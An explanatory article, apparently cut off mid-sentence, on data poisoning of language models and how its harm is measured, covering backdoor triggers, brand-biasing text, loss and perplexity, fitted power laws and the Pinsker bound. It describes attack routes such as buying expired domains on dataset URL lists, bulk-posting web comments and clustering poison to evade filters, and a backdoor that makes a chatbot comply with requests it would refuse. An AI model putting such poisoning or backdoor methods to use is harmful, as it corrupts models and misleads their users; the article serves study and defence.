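# Measuring harm from deliberate corruption of AI training data

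## What data poisoning is and what counts as harm from it

Data poisoning is deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Any system that learns from examples is vulnerable, and the earliest known attacks, in the 2000s, targeted spam filters and software that recognises computer worms. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, give attackers much more opportunity because their developers collect more training text from the open web than anyone could read.

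The word "deliberately" separates poisoning from the many honest errors on the web, which models also learn. The definition excludes two related attacks. In one, called model poisoning, an attacker edits the model's internal numbers directly. In the other, an attacker plants text on a page that a chatbot looks up while answering, without changing the model itself.

Harm is harder to define. A false sentence in a dataset causes harm only if it changes the model's probabilities, then its answers, and then what someone does because of those answers. Researchers measure these changes separately, in units that can't be converted into one another.

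### How a language model learns, and where poison gets in

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the developer feeds the model text from a huge collection, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make that token slightly more probable in that context. The developer repeats this process many times. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training data. The resulting model, called a base model, is good at continuing text but is not yet a good assistant.

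Fine-tuning continues the procedure on a much smaller and cleaner dataset, in which people have paired prompts with the answers they want. In preference tuning, people compare answers and mark the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model to favour answers that the second model scores highly.

Outsiders reach pretraining data through the web. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a domain on the list and put new content at the old address. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied the comment boxes under other people's pages, where a script can post in bulk. Their attacker doesn't know which pages a crawler will collect or which ones the developer's filters will discard, and so has to post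 a large number of comments.

Fine-tuning and preference data come from fewer people, though not always trusted ones. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers may deliberately source both from large numbers of human participants. A paid annotator who keeps marking the worse of two answers as the better is poisoning the model. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a survey for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists insiders among the plausible attackers, along with states, criminals and business rivals. An insider could presumably poison data at any stage, including by adding text after the filters have run. Documented cases of poisoning go back at least to Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016.

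The same number of poisoned documents can make up a very different share of the data depending on the training stage. If an attacker gets 100 documents into a pretraining set of a billion, the poison rate (the poisoned fraction of the data) is 0.00001%. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, it is 1%. The poison count (the absolute number) is 100 in both cases. Whether the rate or the count determines the damage is an empirical question. For at least one kind of attack, it seems to be the count. Graf and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough, regardless of model or dataset size.

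### What attackers want

The least targeted attacks aim to make the model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because a system that works badly enough might as well be down. In an early demonstration, researchers trained a spam filter on spam that included long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks usually detectable because routine accuracy figures drop.

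Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and doesn't affect the model's general quality. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or something less obvious. For example, an attacker might teach a chatbot to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse when the prompt contains a certain odd phrase. The NIST glossary adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, because otherwise ordinary users would set off the behaviour by accident and become suspicious.

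An attacker may also want to bias ordinary answers without using a trigger. Graf and colleagues wrote short passages favouring one of two rivals (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna) and mixed them into pretraining text. One passage describes Citroën as the better brand for rural driving and rough roads. They then checked whether the trained model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising Citroën than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A diffuse effect is a small change like this in the probability of certain answers, spread over many ordinary prompts, and no single answer need look outrageous.

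NIST has no exact name for poisoning that gives a model a general bias, such as towards a brand. Its "targeted poisoning" changes the model's output on "a small number of targeted samples", which better describes planting a single falsehood, such as a wrong capital for France. The closest category is subpopulation poisoning, which targets a whole group of inputs. Otherwise, a general bias fits only the broad class of integrity violations, which also includes backdoors and covers any attack that makes the system's output serve the attacker's objective. The boundaries between these categories are not very sharp, because one of the examples of targeted poisoning for language models involves a trigger word, which is typical of backdoors.

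### Loss, nats and perplexity

The standard measure of how well a model predicts text is its loss, the average negative log probability it assigns to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The following example uses invented probabilities to show how two models might predict the last three tokens of the sentence "The patient should take two tablets daily".

| Actual token | Clean model | −ln p | Poisoned model | −ln p |
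|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | 1/4 | 1.386 | 1/4 | 1.386 |
| tablets | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| daily | 1/8 | 2.079 | 1/10 | 2.303 |
| Loss (average) | | 1.386 | | 1.461 |
| Perplexity | | 4.00 | | 4.31 |

The clean model's three terms add up to 4.159 nats, so its loss is 4.159 / 3 = 1.386 nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.386 = 4. This means the clean model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

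The poisoned model's loss is 0.074 nats higher. This difference, when both models predict the same clean text, is the excess loss. It depends only on the probability each model gave to the token that actually came next. "Daily" has lost 2.5 percentage points to some other token, and the excess loss is 0.074 nats whether that token is "nightly" or "hourly".

### The matched clean model

To measure excess loss, researchers subtract the loss of a matched clean model, which they train in the same way and on the same data but without the poison. Every other measurement of poisoning also needs a clean model for comparison. Training changes a model in many ways at once, and without a clean model researchers cannot tell which changes the poison caused.

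Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, took a finished model with 9 billion parameters and trained it further on false statements about capital cities. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell 4.39 points. A copy of the original model that went through the same training with the true capitals fell almost as far. The model trained on false statements scored 0.31 points lower than the copy, with a 95% interval (from 0.86 points lower to 0.24 higher) that includes zero. Further training therefore caused most of the drop, whether the statements were true or false.

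Guessing the baseline does not work either. Graf and colleagues' clean models favoured the attacker's choice of two rival companies in 51% to 57% of comparisons, not the 50% one might expect. After fine-tuning, their smallest model favoured the attacker's choice in 63.9% of comparisons when poison had made up 0.1% of its pretraining tokens. That is 7.4 points above its clean counterpart, at 56.5%, but a guessed baseline of 50% would put the tilt at 13.9 points.

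Comparing the poisoned model with a single clean model may not be enough, because two training runs on identical data still produce somewhat different models if the random seed differs. Tian and Rizoiu therefore trained a second clean model and subtracted the disagreement between the two clean models from the apparent effect of the poison. Researchers must also choose what replaces the poison in the clean data. The capitals experiment used true statements about the same countries, so it compared false teaching with true teaching. A comparison with no teaching would probably give a slightly different result.

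Training matched models with and without the poisoned documents is expensive. Outsiders cannot do this for a commercial chatbot, and its developer would first have to know which documents to leave out. The controlled pretraining runs of Graf and colleagues stop at 1.3 billion parameters, so applying their results to much larger models is extrapolation.

### From planted text to injury

The path from a planted document to an injured person runs through several quantities, each with its own measure.

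| Link | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Amount of poison | Poison rate or poison count |
| The model's probabilities | Excess loss on clean text; change in the log probability of particular answers |
| The model's answers | Share of test prompts that get the bad answer, compared with the clean model; for a backdoor, the attack success rate (the share of test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears) |
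| Decisions | Share of choices that come out differently |
| Injury | Money lost, patients harmed and the like |

Hershkovitz compares a similar path to a three-storey building, with data on the ground floor, algorithms above it, and applications, where model output meets human judgement, at the top. The effect on a model need not be proportional to the amount of poison in its data. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model of Graf and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in poison, from 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens, raised the tilt only from 11.2 to 19.0 percentage points. Fine-tuning on clean data then reduced it to 2.6 points.

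A shift in a model's probabilities often has to pass a threshold before it changes the answer. If a system always gives its highest-scoring option, the answer changes only when another option overtakes it. Tian and Rizoiu looked at capitals that a small poisoned model still got right. On average, the true capital's lead over the false one had shrunk from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15, or from odds of about 98 million to one to 1.16 to one. A further shift of 0.2 nats would have reversed the answer. When a system picks its answers at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, small shifts in probability show up as small changes in how often it gives each answer.

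Poisoning can change a model's direct answers much more than it changes decisions based on the model's answers. At the heaviest dose, 1,000 false statements per country, the eight models that Tian and Rizoiu tested preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. But when a fixed rule picked a capital from eight cards using only a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, picks of the false capital rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the matched clean models. The increase was smaller partly because the rule could correct one wrong answer in seven, and partly because the models did not apply the false fact consistently when the question took another form.

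Whether a wrong decision injures anyone depends on the stakes and on whether somebody catches it in time. A driver who buys the second-best car loses little. Hershkovitz cites a 2018 study of the blood thinner warfarin as evidence that small, targeted changes to biomedical data can misdirect clinical models. Errors in those models could be fatal.

Counting bad answers at least puts very different attacks on one scale. Over N prompts, the expected number of extra bad answers is N × f × Δ, where f is the share of prompts that the poison affects and Δ is the rise in the probability of a bad answer on those prompts. Take a chatbot that answers a billion prompts, and a backdoor that always works but whose trigger turns up in one prompt per million:

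10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 1 = 1,000 bad answers.

Now take a tilt that touches every thousandth prompt, say all questions about one medicine, and raises the chance of a bad answer there from 2.0% to 2.1%:

10⁹ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 1,000 bad answers.

The backdoor and the tilt add the same number of bad answers, but they differ in almost every other way. Anyone who types the trigger sees the backdoor immediately, and its attack success rate is 100%. The tilted model gives 21,000 bad answers where a matched clean model would have given 20,000, and inspecting single answers can't show which thousand the poison added. The injuries may also differ, because someone who knows the trigger can choose the moment and the victim, while the tilt affects anyone who happens to ask about the medicine.

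## How much poisoned data raises a model's loss

To measure excess loss, a researcher trains a poisoned model and its matched clean model with the same architecture, number of training tokens and learning-rate schedule (the step size at each point in training). The researcher then measures both models' loss on clean text that neither was trained on. Repeating this at several poison rates gives a curve of excess loss against poison rate.

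Some papers report the relative rise in perplexity instead, which follows directly from the excess loss:

relative rise in perplexity = e^(excess loss) − 1

The excess loss of 0.074 nats in the "two tablets daily" example corresponds to a 7.7% rise in perplexity. For small effects, the excess loss in nats nearly equals the fractional rise in perplexity, so 0.010 nats is a rise of about 1.0%.

If the clean and poisoned runs use the same total number of tokens, the poisoned model trains on less clean text, a fifth less at a poison rate of 20%. Some of its excess loss then comes from the missing text and would remain if harmless filler replaced the poison. Researchers can match the amount of clean text instead, but then the poisoned model trains for longer.

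### Attacks designed to raise error

The first careful measurements involved small classifiers, which sort messages or images into two classes. Their error is the share of test examples they misclassify. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) derived an upper bound on the loss any attacker could cause when the defender discards outliers and trains on the rest.

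The core of the argument is short. Let ε be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned examples together, so its total can't exceed that of any other model θ. The total for θ is at most its clean loss plus ε times its loss on the single worst example that the filter lets through. Loss in this setting is never negative, so the clean part of the trained model's loss can't exceed the total either. Therefore:

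clean loss of the poisoned model ≤ clean loss of θ + ε × (worst loss of θ on any example that passes the filter)

This holds for every θ, and the θ that minimizes the right-hand side gives the tightest bound. The bound doesn't depend on which poison the attacker chooses, so it covers every attack that gets past the filter. It does assume that the dataset is large enough for training loss to resemble test loss, and that outliers in the clean data have little influence. The method also produces a candidate attack, which often came close to the bound. Two image datasets were fairly resistant even with a simple filter. On a dataset of film reviews, 3% poison could raise the error from 12% to 23%.

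A year later, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past common data filters. They placed poisoned examples close together so that none looked isolated, and searched for the most harmful positions that the filters would still accept. With 3% poison, they raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and the error on the film reviews from 12% to 29%.

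Both papers are now mainly of historical interest, though they remain a useful warning about what optimised poison can do. Their attacks targeted linear classifiers, whose training can reliably find the best solution. The bound depends on this, and neural network training doesn't guarantee it. Later experiments on language models found far smaller effects relative to the amount of poison, but they used much cruder poison. None of the three studies below searched for the text that would raise loss the most.

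### Random noise in pretraining text

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, studied the garbage text that web crawls pick up from decoding errors and abandoned sites. They trained models with the design and size of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, on about 8 billion tokens of web text. To imitate garbage text, they drew random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 and made roughly 100 of them more frequent, because real garbage tends to be repetitive. The noise made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. The experiment doesn't set an upper limit on the harm an attacker could do, because the researchers didn't choose the noise to be harmful.

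With 5% noise, loss on clean text rose by about 0.2%, and with 20% noise it rose by about 1%. If, for example, the clean model's loss were 3 nats, these increases would be 0.006 and 0.03 nats, which would raise perplexity by 0.6% and 3%. The gap was even smaller when Ru and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of clean text, so some of the gap came from missing text rather than the noise itself.

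Their explanation is that a string of random tokens never looks like the start of an English sentence, so a model can learn to continue noise one way and English another with little conflict. Assuming that noise and clean text never share a context, they derived a threshold poison rate below which noise does not change the optimum. They also predicted from this analysis that noise would raise the loss on clean text less if it was easier to learn. To test this, they used 5% noise drawn from a narrow band of the vocabulary. The model predicted this noise better than noise drawn from a broader range, and its loss on clean text was lower.

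Random noise does little damage because a model can use context to tell it apart from ordinary text. That reason probably doesn't apply to plausible falsehoods. A false statement about a capital city begins exactly like a true one, so the model can't use context to separate them.

Loss was also a poor predictor of how useful the models were. Ru and colleagues used each model's internal features to train simple classifiers on four text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Loss rose with the noise, but average accuracy with a linear classifier hardly changed. It was 71.16% for the clean model, and 71.28%, 71.13% and 71.26% at 1%, 5% and 20% noise. The model with narrow-band noise had a lower loss than the one with 5% broad noise, but also a lower average accuracy, at 69.78%.

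That last result is weak because the deficit disappears with a different classifier. When a small neural network replaced the linear classifier, the narrow-band model scored 71.08% and the 5% broad-noise model 70.93%. Still, a lower loss didn't reliably mean better features. The choice of test text also mattered, as the models with added noise had lower loss than the clean model on text from Wikipedia and arXiv, a repository of scientific papers.

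### Noise that makes training diverge

Even when the average effect is small, an occasional training run can fail badly. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) examined whether random noise can make training diverge, meaning that the loss climbs and stays high. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats per token above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps. This 0.5-nat threshold is many times the excess loss that 20% noise caused in the GPT-2 experiments.

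Zhang and colleagues added noise to part of the training data for Meta's Llama 4 and trained models of 472 million to 5.2 billion parameters, repeating each setting with 20 random seeds. No run on clean data diverged at any size, but some runs with noise did, and whether a run diverged could depend on the seed alone. They show four runs of one 1.3-billion-parameter model with 15% noise, two of which diverged while two continued normally.

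Zhang and colleagues found that the kind of noise mattered a great deal. They varied the number of different tokens in the noise from five to the full vocabulary of 200,000, and fewer different tokens led to more divergence. The choice of five tokens made almost no difference, even between very common tokens and ones absent from the clean data. Inserting noise between the words of a document was worse than overwriting the words. Training GPT-2-sized models on noise from the whole vocabulary is therefore a mild case, and Zhang and colleagues criticise the earlier study for testing only a narrow kind of noise.

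Larger models diverged more often, and depth mattered more than width. In the most extreme case, a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 3 of 20 runs (15%) at a noise rate of only 5%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3% and 38%. These runs used the most destabilising noise the researchers had found, and the model lacked a normalisation step inside the attention layers that is commonly used to stabilise training. A developer with a more cautious setup might see fewer failures.

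Average excess loss would describe these results badly, because most runs are nearly unharmed and a few fail completely. A developer watching the loss would notice a failure and stop the run, so the damage is mostly wasted computing time and delay, and few users would talk to the resulting model. An attacker who wants to bias a model's answers therefore has good reason to avoid causing such a failure.

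### The fitted power law

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) examined how excess loss grows as the poison rate rises, which neither noise study had worked out. They trained models of five sizes (135, 388, 490, 774 and 1,287 million parameters) on C4, a large collection of web text, and compared each poisoned model with a matched clean one.

Their poison consisted of short exchanges between a user and an assistant. Each user message contained the same trigger, a half-width Japanese full stop repeated ten times. In one version the assistant replied with random characters, and in the other it replied with a French translation of the opening of an English document. The researchers built a pool of 100,000 exchanges and inserted them at random places among the clean documents until the poison reached its target share of the tokens. They scored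 the models on ordinary clean text and did not measure whether the trigger worked. They used higher poison rates than studies of triggered attacks do because they wanted a visible drop in general quality.

The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poison rate ε:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this relationship is a straight line with slope a. A higher exponent a means the damage falls faster as the poison rate falls. If the poison rate falls tenfold, Δ falls by a factor of about 3 when a is 0.5, 10 when a is 1, 32 when a is 1.5 and 100 when a is 2.

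The paper graphs the fitted values of a and C, which changed during training and did so differently in small and large models, so there is no universal exponent. In the smaller models, the exponent started near 1 and fell towards 0, so the amount of poison mattered less and less late in training. In the larger models, it also started near 1 but then rose above it. At the end of the planned training, both a and C were higher in larger models.

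Because the larger model has both a higher C and a higher a, the ranking of the models can depend on the poison rate. At high rates the larger model has more excess loss, but its excess loss shrinks faster as the rate falls, so below some rate the formula predicts that it has less than the smaller model. Differences in training length slightly complicate the comparison between sizes. The longest run, for the largest model, used 39.9 billion tokens according to the paper's table, about twice what the paper's formula for the training budget gives. Since the exponent changes with training time, some of the apparent effect of size may be an effect of longer training.

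The GPT-2 results are compatible with an exponent slightly above 1. Raising the noise fourfold, from 5% to 20%, increased the excess loss about fivefold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.2. This estimate is rough because it comes from two rounded figures, but an exponent of 2 would have required a sixteenfold increase in excess loss, from 0.2% to 3.2%.

### Why loss should grow with the square of the poison rate

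Theory predicts an exponent of 2. Halder and colleagues proved that, under smoothness conditions, excess loss is proportional to the square of the poison rate when that rate is small. The simplest case is a model with one adjustable parameter.

Suppose the clean data are numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is a bell curve with variance fixed at 1, and training adjusts only its centre, μ. Its loss on a number x is

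½(x − μ)² + ½ ln(2π)

Now replace a fraction ε of the data with poison whose mean is m. Training minimises the average loss by moving the centre to the mean of the whole mixture:

μ = (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × m = εm

To get the excess loss, score this model on clean data. The average of (x − μ)² over clean data is 1 + μ², compared with 1 for the clean model. Half the difference is

excess loss = ½(εm)²

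The table shows the result for poison with mean m = 1. An "answer" here is a number drawn at random from the fitted bell curve, and the third column gives the chance that it is positive.

| Poison rate | Fitted centre | Chance of a positive answer | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.00% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 50.04% | 0.0000005 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 50.40% | 0.00005 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 53.98% | 0.005 |

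The shift in a model's answers grows in proportion to the fraction of training data that is poisoned, while the excess loss grows with the square of that fraction. Reducing the poison from 10% to 1% therefore cuts the shift about tenfold and the excess loss about a hundredfold. At a low poison rate, the excess loss can be tiny while the shift in answers is much larger, within bounds derived in the next section.

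The general proof follows the same steps for a model with any number of parameters. Training on the mixture minimises (1 − ε) times the clean loss plus ε times the loss on poison. At the clean optimum the clean loss is flat, so the only pull on the parameters comes from the poison, and its strength is proportional to ε. Write g for the slope of the poison loss at that point, and H for the curvature of the clean training loss, which measures how sharply it rises away from its minimum. The parameters move until the curvature balances the pull:

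shift in parameters ≈ −ε H⁻¹g

The clean test loss is also at its minimum before this shift, so a small step has no first-order effect on it. What remains is half the curvature times the square of the step. If G is the curvature of the test loss, then

excess loss ≈ (ε²/2) gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

In the bell-curve example H and G are both 1 and g is −m, which gives ½(εm)² again.

The theorem assumes that the losses are analytic (a strong form of smoothness) and that the clean training loss curves upwards in every direction from its optimum. It also assumes that training reaches this optimum and that the clean test loss has its minimum at the same place. Because the losses are analytic, only whole-number powers of ε can appear, and the shared minimum removes the first power.

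### Why the measured exponents are not 2

Real pretraining violates at least one of these conditions, because developers stop before the model reaches an optimum. The effect is easy to see in the bell-curve example. Suppose the clean model's centre is at b instead of 0 when training stops, and the poison moves it by a further εm. The excess loss becomes

½(b + εm)² − ½b² = bεm + ½(εm)²

With b = 0.1, m = 1 and ε = 0.01, the excess loss is 0.00105 nats, 21 times the 0.00005 nats of the fully trained case. Almost all of it comes from the term proportional to ε. If b is −0.1 instead, the poison pushes the model towards the right answer and the excess loss is negative. A similar effect could explain why noise lowered the loss on Wikipedia and arXiv text, although Ru and colleagues did not test this.

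Halder and colleagues include such a linear term in their analysis, but argue that it cannot explain the fractional exponents of the larger models. They take a fractional exponent to indicate that the smoothness condition itself fails. This follows from the theorem as the poison rate approaches zero, but it is less convincing over a limited range of rates, because the sum of a linear term and a squared term can look very much like a fractional power.

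If excess loss were 0.1ε + ε², where ε is the poison rate, it would be 0.0075 nats at a poison rate of 5% and 0.06 nats at 20%. Excess loss would rise eightfold for a fourfold increase in poison, so a power law through those two points would have an exponent of exactly 1.5. At 10%, the power law gives 0.0212 nats and the original curve gives 0.0200. Distinguishing between them would take very precise measurements or a much wider range of poison rates.

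The researchers' preferred explanation depends on rare examples. In heavy-tailed data, extreme examples are uncommon but still common enough to carry much of the information. Suppose a learning procedure limits the influence of any single example to a threshold τ. A higher threshold preserves more of the clean information but gives poison more influence. If the procedure raises the threshold as poison becomes scarcer, to balance the error from lost information against the error from poison, the result is a fractional exponent.

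Halder and colleagues worked this out exactly for a simplified regression model. A number q describes the tail, and the probability that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. They found two different exponents, depending on how much data there is for each parameter:

| Situation | Exponent | Value for q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data for each parameter | 2 − 2/q | 1 |
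| Parameters and data in a fixed ratio, with poison very rare | q/(q + 2) | 0.5 |

With plenty of data, every parameter receives many clean examples and a few poisoned ones, so the poison is diluted everywhere, as in the bell-curve example. When data are scarce, most parameters receive no poison, but those that do have too few clean examples to outweigh it. Lowering the poison rate then damages fewer parameters, but each about as badly as before, so the excess loss falls more slowly than it does with plenty of data. Simulations of the simplified model agreed with both formulas.

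Halder and colleagues hypothesize that limited training time acts as the threshold in real language models. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, training for a time T completes a fraction 1 − e^(−λT) of the adjustment, which is over 99% when λT is 5 and about 1% when λT is 0.01. Longer training therefore reaches flatter directions, in which a weak pull from the poison eventually moves the parameters a long way. Meanwhile, less clean information remains to be learned. If the error from what remains falls as T^(−β) and the influence of the poison grows as T^γ, the two balance at an exponent of 2β/(β + γ).

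The argument requires a heavy-tailed distribution of 1/λ, where λ is the curvature along a direction, so many directions must be very flat. The researchers checked this on one model with 168 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens. Over the range they could resolve, the fraction of directions with curvature below λ grew roughly as λ^0.3, which fits the assumption. They did not measure how the clean information and the poison are spread over those directions. With the neutral values they suggest for these unknowns, their formula gives an exponent of about 1.13. They present the account as a plausible mechanism that rests on untested assumptions.

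This explanation seems to work less well for the small models, whose exponents fell towards 0. The researchers get an exponent of 0 by comparing each poison rate at its own crossover time, when the linear and squared terms are equal, which comes later for lower rates. But the experiments compared all poison rates at the same point in training. At any single time, a positive linear term plus a positive squared term gives an exponent between 1 and 2, so something else must flatten the curve. A model may soon learn to give the odd replies only in exchanges that contain the trigger, so that further copies barely affect its predictions elsewhere.

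The exponent matters most when extrapolating to the low poison rates that an outside attacker might achieve. If 10% poison raises perplexity by 1%, then at a poison rate of 0.001%, an exponent of 1 predicts a rise of 0.0001%, while an exponent of 2 predicts a rise 10,000 times smaller, 0.00000001%. Both are almost certainly too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs. Halder and colleagues warn that their law may not hold at arbitrarily low rates, since the scarce-data exponent could apply there instead.

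## What a small rise in loss can and cannot rule out

Predicted rises in loss this small sometimes mean that poison at very low rates does almost nothing, but not always. The easiest way to find out when they do is to start with an ideal learner, one that reproduces the distribution of its training text exactly.

### The ideal learner

Let P(x) be the probability of drawing document x from clean text, and A(x) the probability of drawing it from the attacker's text. If a fraction ε of the training documents are poisoned, a random training document is x with probability

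Q(x) = (1 − ε)P(x) + εA(x)

The ideal learner assigns exactly this probability to every document. Since εA(x) can't be negative, Q(x) is at least (1 − ε)P(x). Taking negative logarithms gives

excess loss on any clean document ≤ −ln(1 − ε)

For small ε, this limit is about ε nats per document, whatever the attacker writes. At a poison rate of 0.1%, it is 0.0010005 nats per document, or about a millionth of a nat per token if documents are 1,000 tokens long.

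The excess loss reaches the limit when the poison never resembles clean text, because the learner then assigns 0.1% of its probability to documents that no clean test contains. Poison that only changes the proportions of things people already write raises the loss less, and at low poisoning rates the increase is proportional to the square of the rate.

Real models can exceed the limit because they can't represent every mixture. In the bell-curve example from the previous section, suppose the poison makes up 1% of the data and has a mean of 20. An ideal learner would fit a large hump at 0 and a tiny one at 20, and its excess loss would be at most 0.01005 nats. The bell-curve model has only one hump, so training moves its centre to 0.2. Its excess loss is then ½ × 0.2² = 0.02 nats, about twice the limit.

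Language models can exceed the limit by much more. In the GPT-2 experiments of Ru and colleagues, 5% random noise raised loss by about 0.006 nats per token, assuming a clean loss of 3 nats. For an ideal learner, with the noise in blocks of 1,000 tokens, the limit would be about 0.00005 nats per token, less than a hundredth of that. Some of the gap arises because the noise displaced clean text, while the derivation assumes unlimited data. Unfinished training probably adds to it. The figure of a millionth of a nat for 0.1% poison therefore assumes perfect learning, and the rise in a real model may be larger.

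### Where the change goes

A user sees only what the model writes after a particular prefix, meaning all the text so far, including the user's question. Let P(s) be the share of clean documents that begin with prefix s, and A(s) the share of poisoned documents that do. Dividing the probability of "s followed by this token" by the probability of s gives the ideal learner's prediction for the next token:

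Q(next | s) = (1 − w) P(next | s) + w A(next | s)

where

w = εA(s) / [(1 − ε)P(s) + εA(s)]

The weight w is the fraction of training documents beginning with the prefix s that are poisoned. It can be large even when the overall poison rate is tiny. The table shows w at a poison rate of 0.1%, assuming every poisoned document begins with s.

| Clean documents that begin with the prefix | Weight on the poison |
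|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.0% |

If an attacker plants a phrase that never occurs in clean text, the ideal learner continues it exactly as the attacker did, however low the poison rate. The loss on clean test text doesn't reflect this, because the phrase never appears there.

On a common topic, the attacker competes with everyone else who writes about it. If w is the poisoned share of training documents with a given prefix, the probability of an answer after that prefix changes by w times the difference between its probability in the poisoned text and in the clean text. To raise a brand's share of recommendations from 50% to 55% with text that always recommends it, the attacker must supply one in ten of the training documents with that prefix (w = 10%). A real model generalises from one prefix to similar ones, so the change may be larger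 or smaller than this formula predicts.

### The argument that small loss means small harm

Someone who treats a small excess loss as proof of safety relies on four premises:

- The clean model's probabilities are close to the true distribution of text.
- The test text resembles the prompts and answers in actual use.
- No single answer can do more than a fixed amount of harm.
- Total harm is the sum of the harms from individual answers.

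The KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, connects loss to answers. The divergence of M from P, written KL(P‖M), is the average of ln(P/M) over text drawn from P. It equals the extra loss from predicting with M when the text follows P, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For a whole answer, it is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over answers drawn from P.

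"Changed answers" also needs a definition, since two identical models that pick answers at random will often disagree. If we pair the clean model's answers with the poisoned model's so that they match as often as possible, the share of pairs that still differ is the total variation distance. This is also the most that poisoning changes the probability of any set of answers, such as all answers that recommend a certain brand.

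Pinsker's inequality connects the two. If K is the KL divergence of the poisoned model from the clean one, per answer, then

share of changed answers ≤ √(K/2)

The proof takes only a few lines. Sort all possible answers into those that the poisoned model gives less often than the clean model, and the rest. Let p be the clean model's probability of giving an answer from the first group, and q the poisoned model's. Then p − q is the total variation distance. Merging answers into groups can only reduce the KL divergence, so

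K ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Subtracting 2(p − q)² from the right-hand side leaves a difference that is zero when q = p and has slope (q − p) × [1/(q(1 − q)) − 4] as q varies. Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the bracket is never negative, so the difference never falls as q moves away from p in either direction. The difference is therefore never negative, so K ≥ 2(p − q)². Rearranging gives the inequality.

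If all four premises hold, the excess loss per answer is close to K. The extra harm over N answers is then at most N × B × √(K/2), where B is the most harm one answer can do. The argument is valid, but each of its premises can fail.

**The clean model is close to the truth.** Any model's loss on clean text is the entropy of the text (the loss of a perfect predictor) plus the model's KL divergence from the true distribution P. The entropy is the same for both models and cancels out:

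excess loss = KL(P‖poisoned model) − KL(P‖clean model)

Excess loss is thus the difference between the two models' distances from the truth, and it can be zero even when the models are far apart. Suppose people recommend a certain brand in 50% of clean text, while the clean model recommends it in 45% of its answers and the poisoned model in 55%. Both models have the same loss, although one answer in ten has changed. If people recommended the brand in 52% of clean text instead, the poisoned model's loss would be 0.008 nats lower per recommendation than the clean model's.

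Nobody knows how far a real model is from the true distribution of text, because nobody knows the entropy of text. But if a larger model's loss is 0.1 nats per token lower, the smaller model must be at least 0.1 nats per token from the true distribution. That 0.1 nats is 100,000 times the ideal learner's excess loss at 0.1% poison.

An auditor who has both models can avoid this problem by measuring the divergence between them directly. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a paper on compressed language models, distinguishes "capability" metrics such as accuracy and perplexity from "distance" metrics such as KL divergence. Excess loss is a capability metric, so it can't be used in Pinsker's inequality, which requires a distance.

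**The test text must resemble actual use.** An average over general text can hide a large change on one topic. Suppose K averages a millionth of a nat per token, all of it from a topic that makes up one token in 100,000. On that topic, K is 0.1 nats per token, or 20 nats for a 200-token answer. Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit above 100%, which rules out nothing for users who ask about the topic. Measuring loss before fine-tuning can also mislead, because users talk to the fine-tuned model, where the poison's effect may be weaker or stronger.

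**Harm per answer has a limit.** For restaurant tips the limit is low, and the argument works well. For drug doses or control software it is so high that the result is correct but useless. If the worst answer could cost $1 million, changing 0.01% of 100 million answers could in principle cost $10 billion.

Adding up the harm from each answer gives the wrong total when the answers have a joint effect. Slightly biased advice to many investors can move a price, and slightly biased advice to many voters can decide a close election, even if no single answer has much effect.

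### Five million changed answers

Even when the premises hold, a very small divergence is compatible with many changed answers. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 million answers of 200 tokens each, and every answer recommends one of two brands. The clean model recommends the attacker's brand 50% of the time and the poisoned model 55%. Apart from that choice, the two models write in the same way. The divergence per answer is

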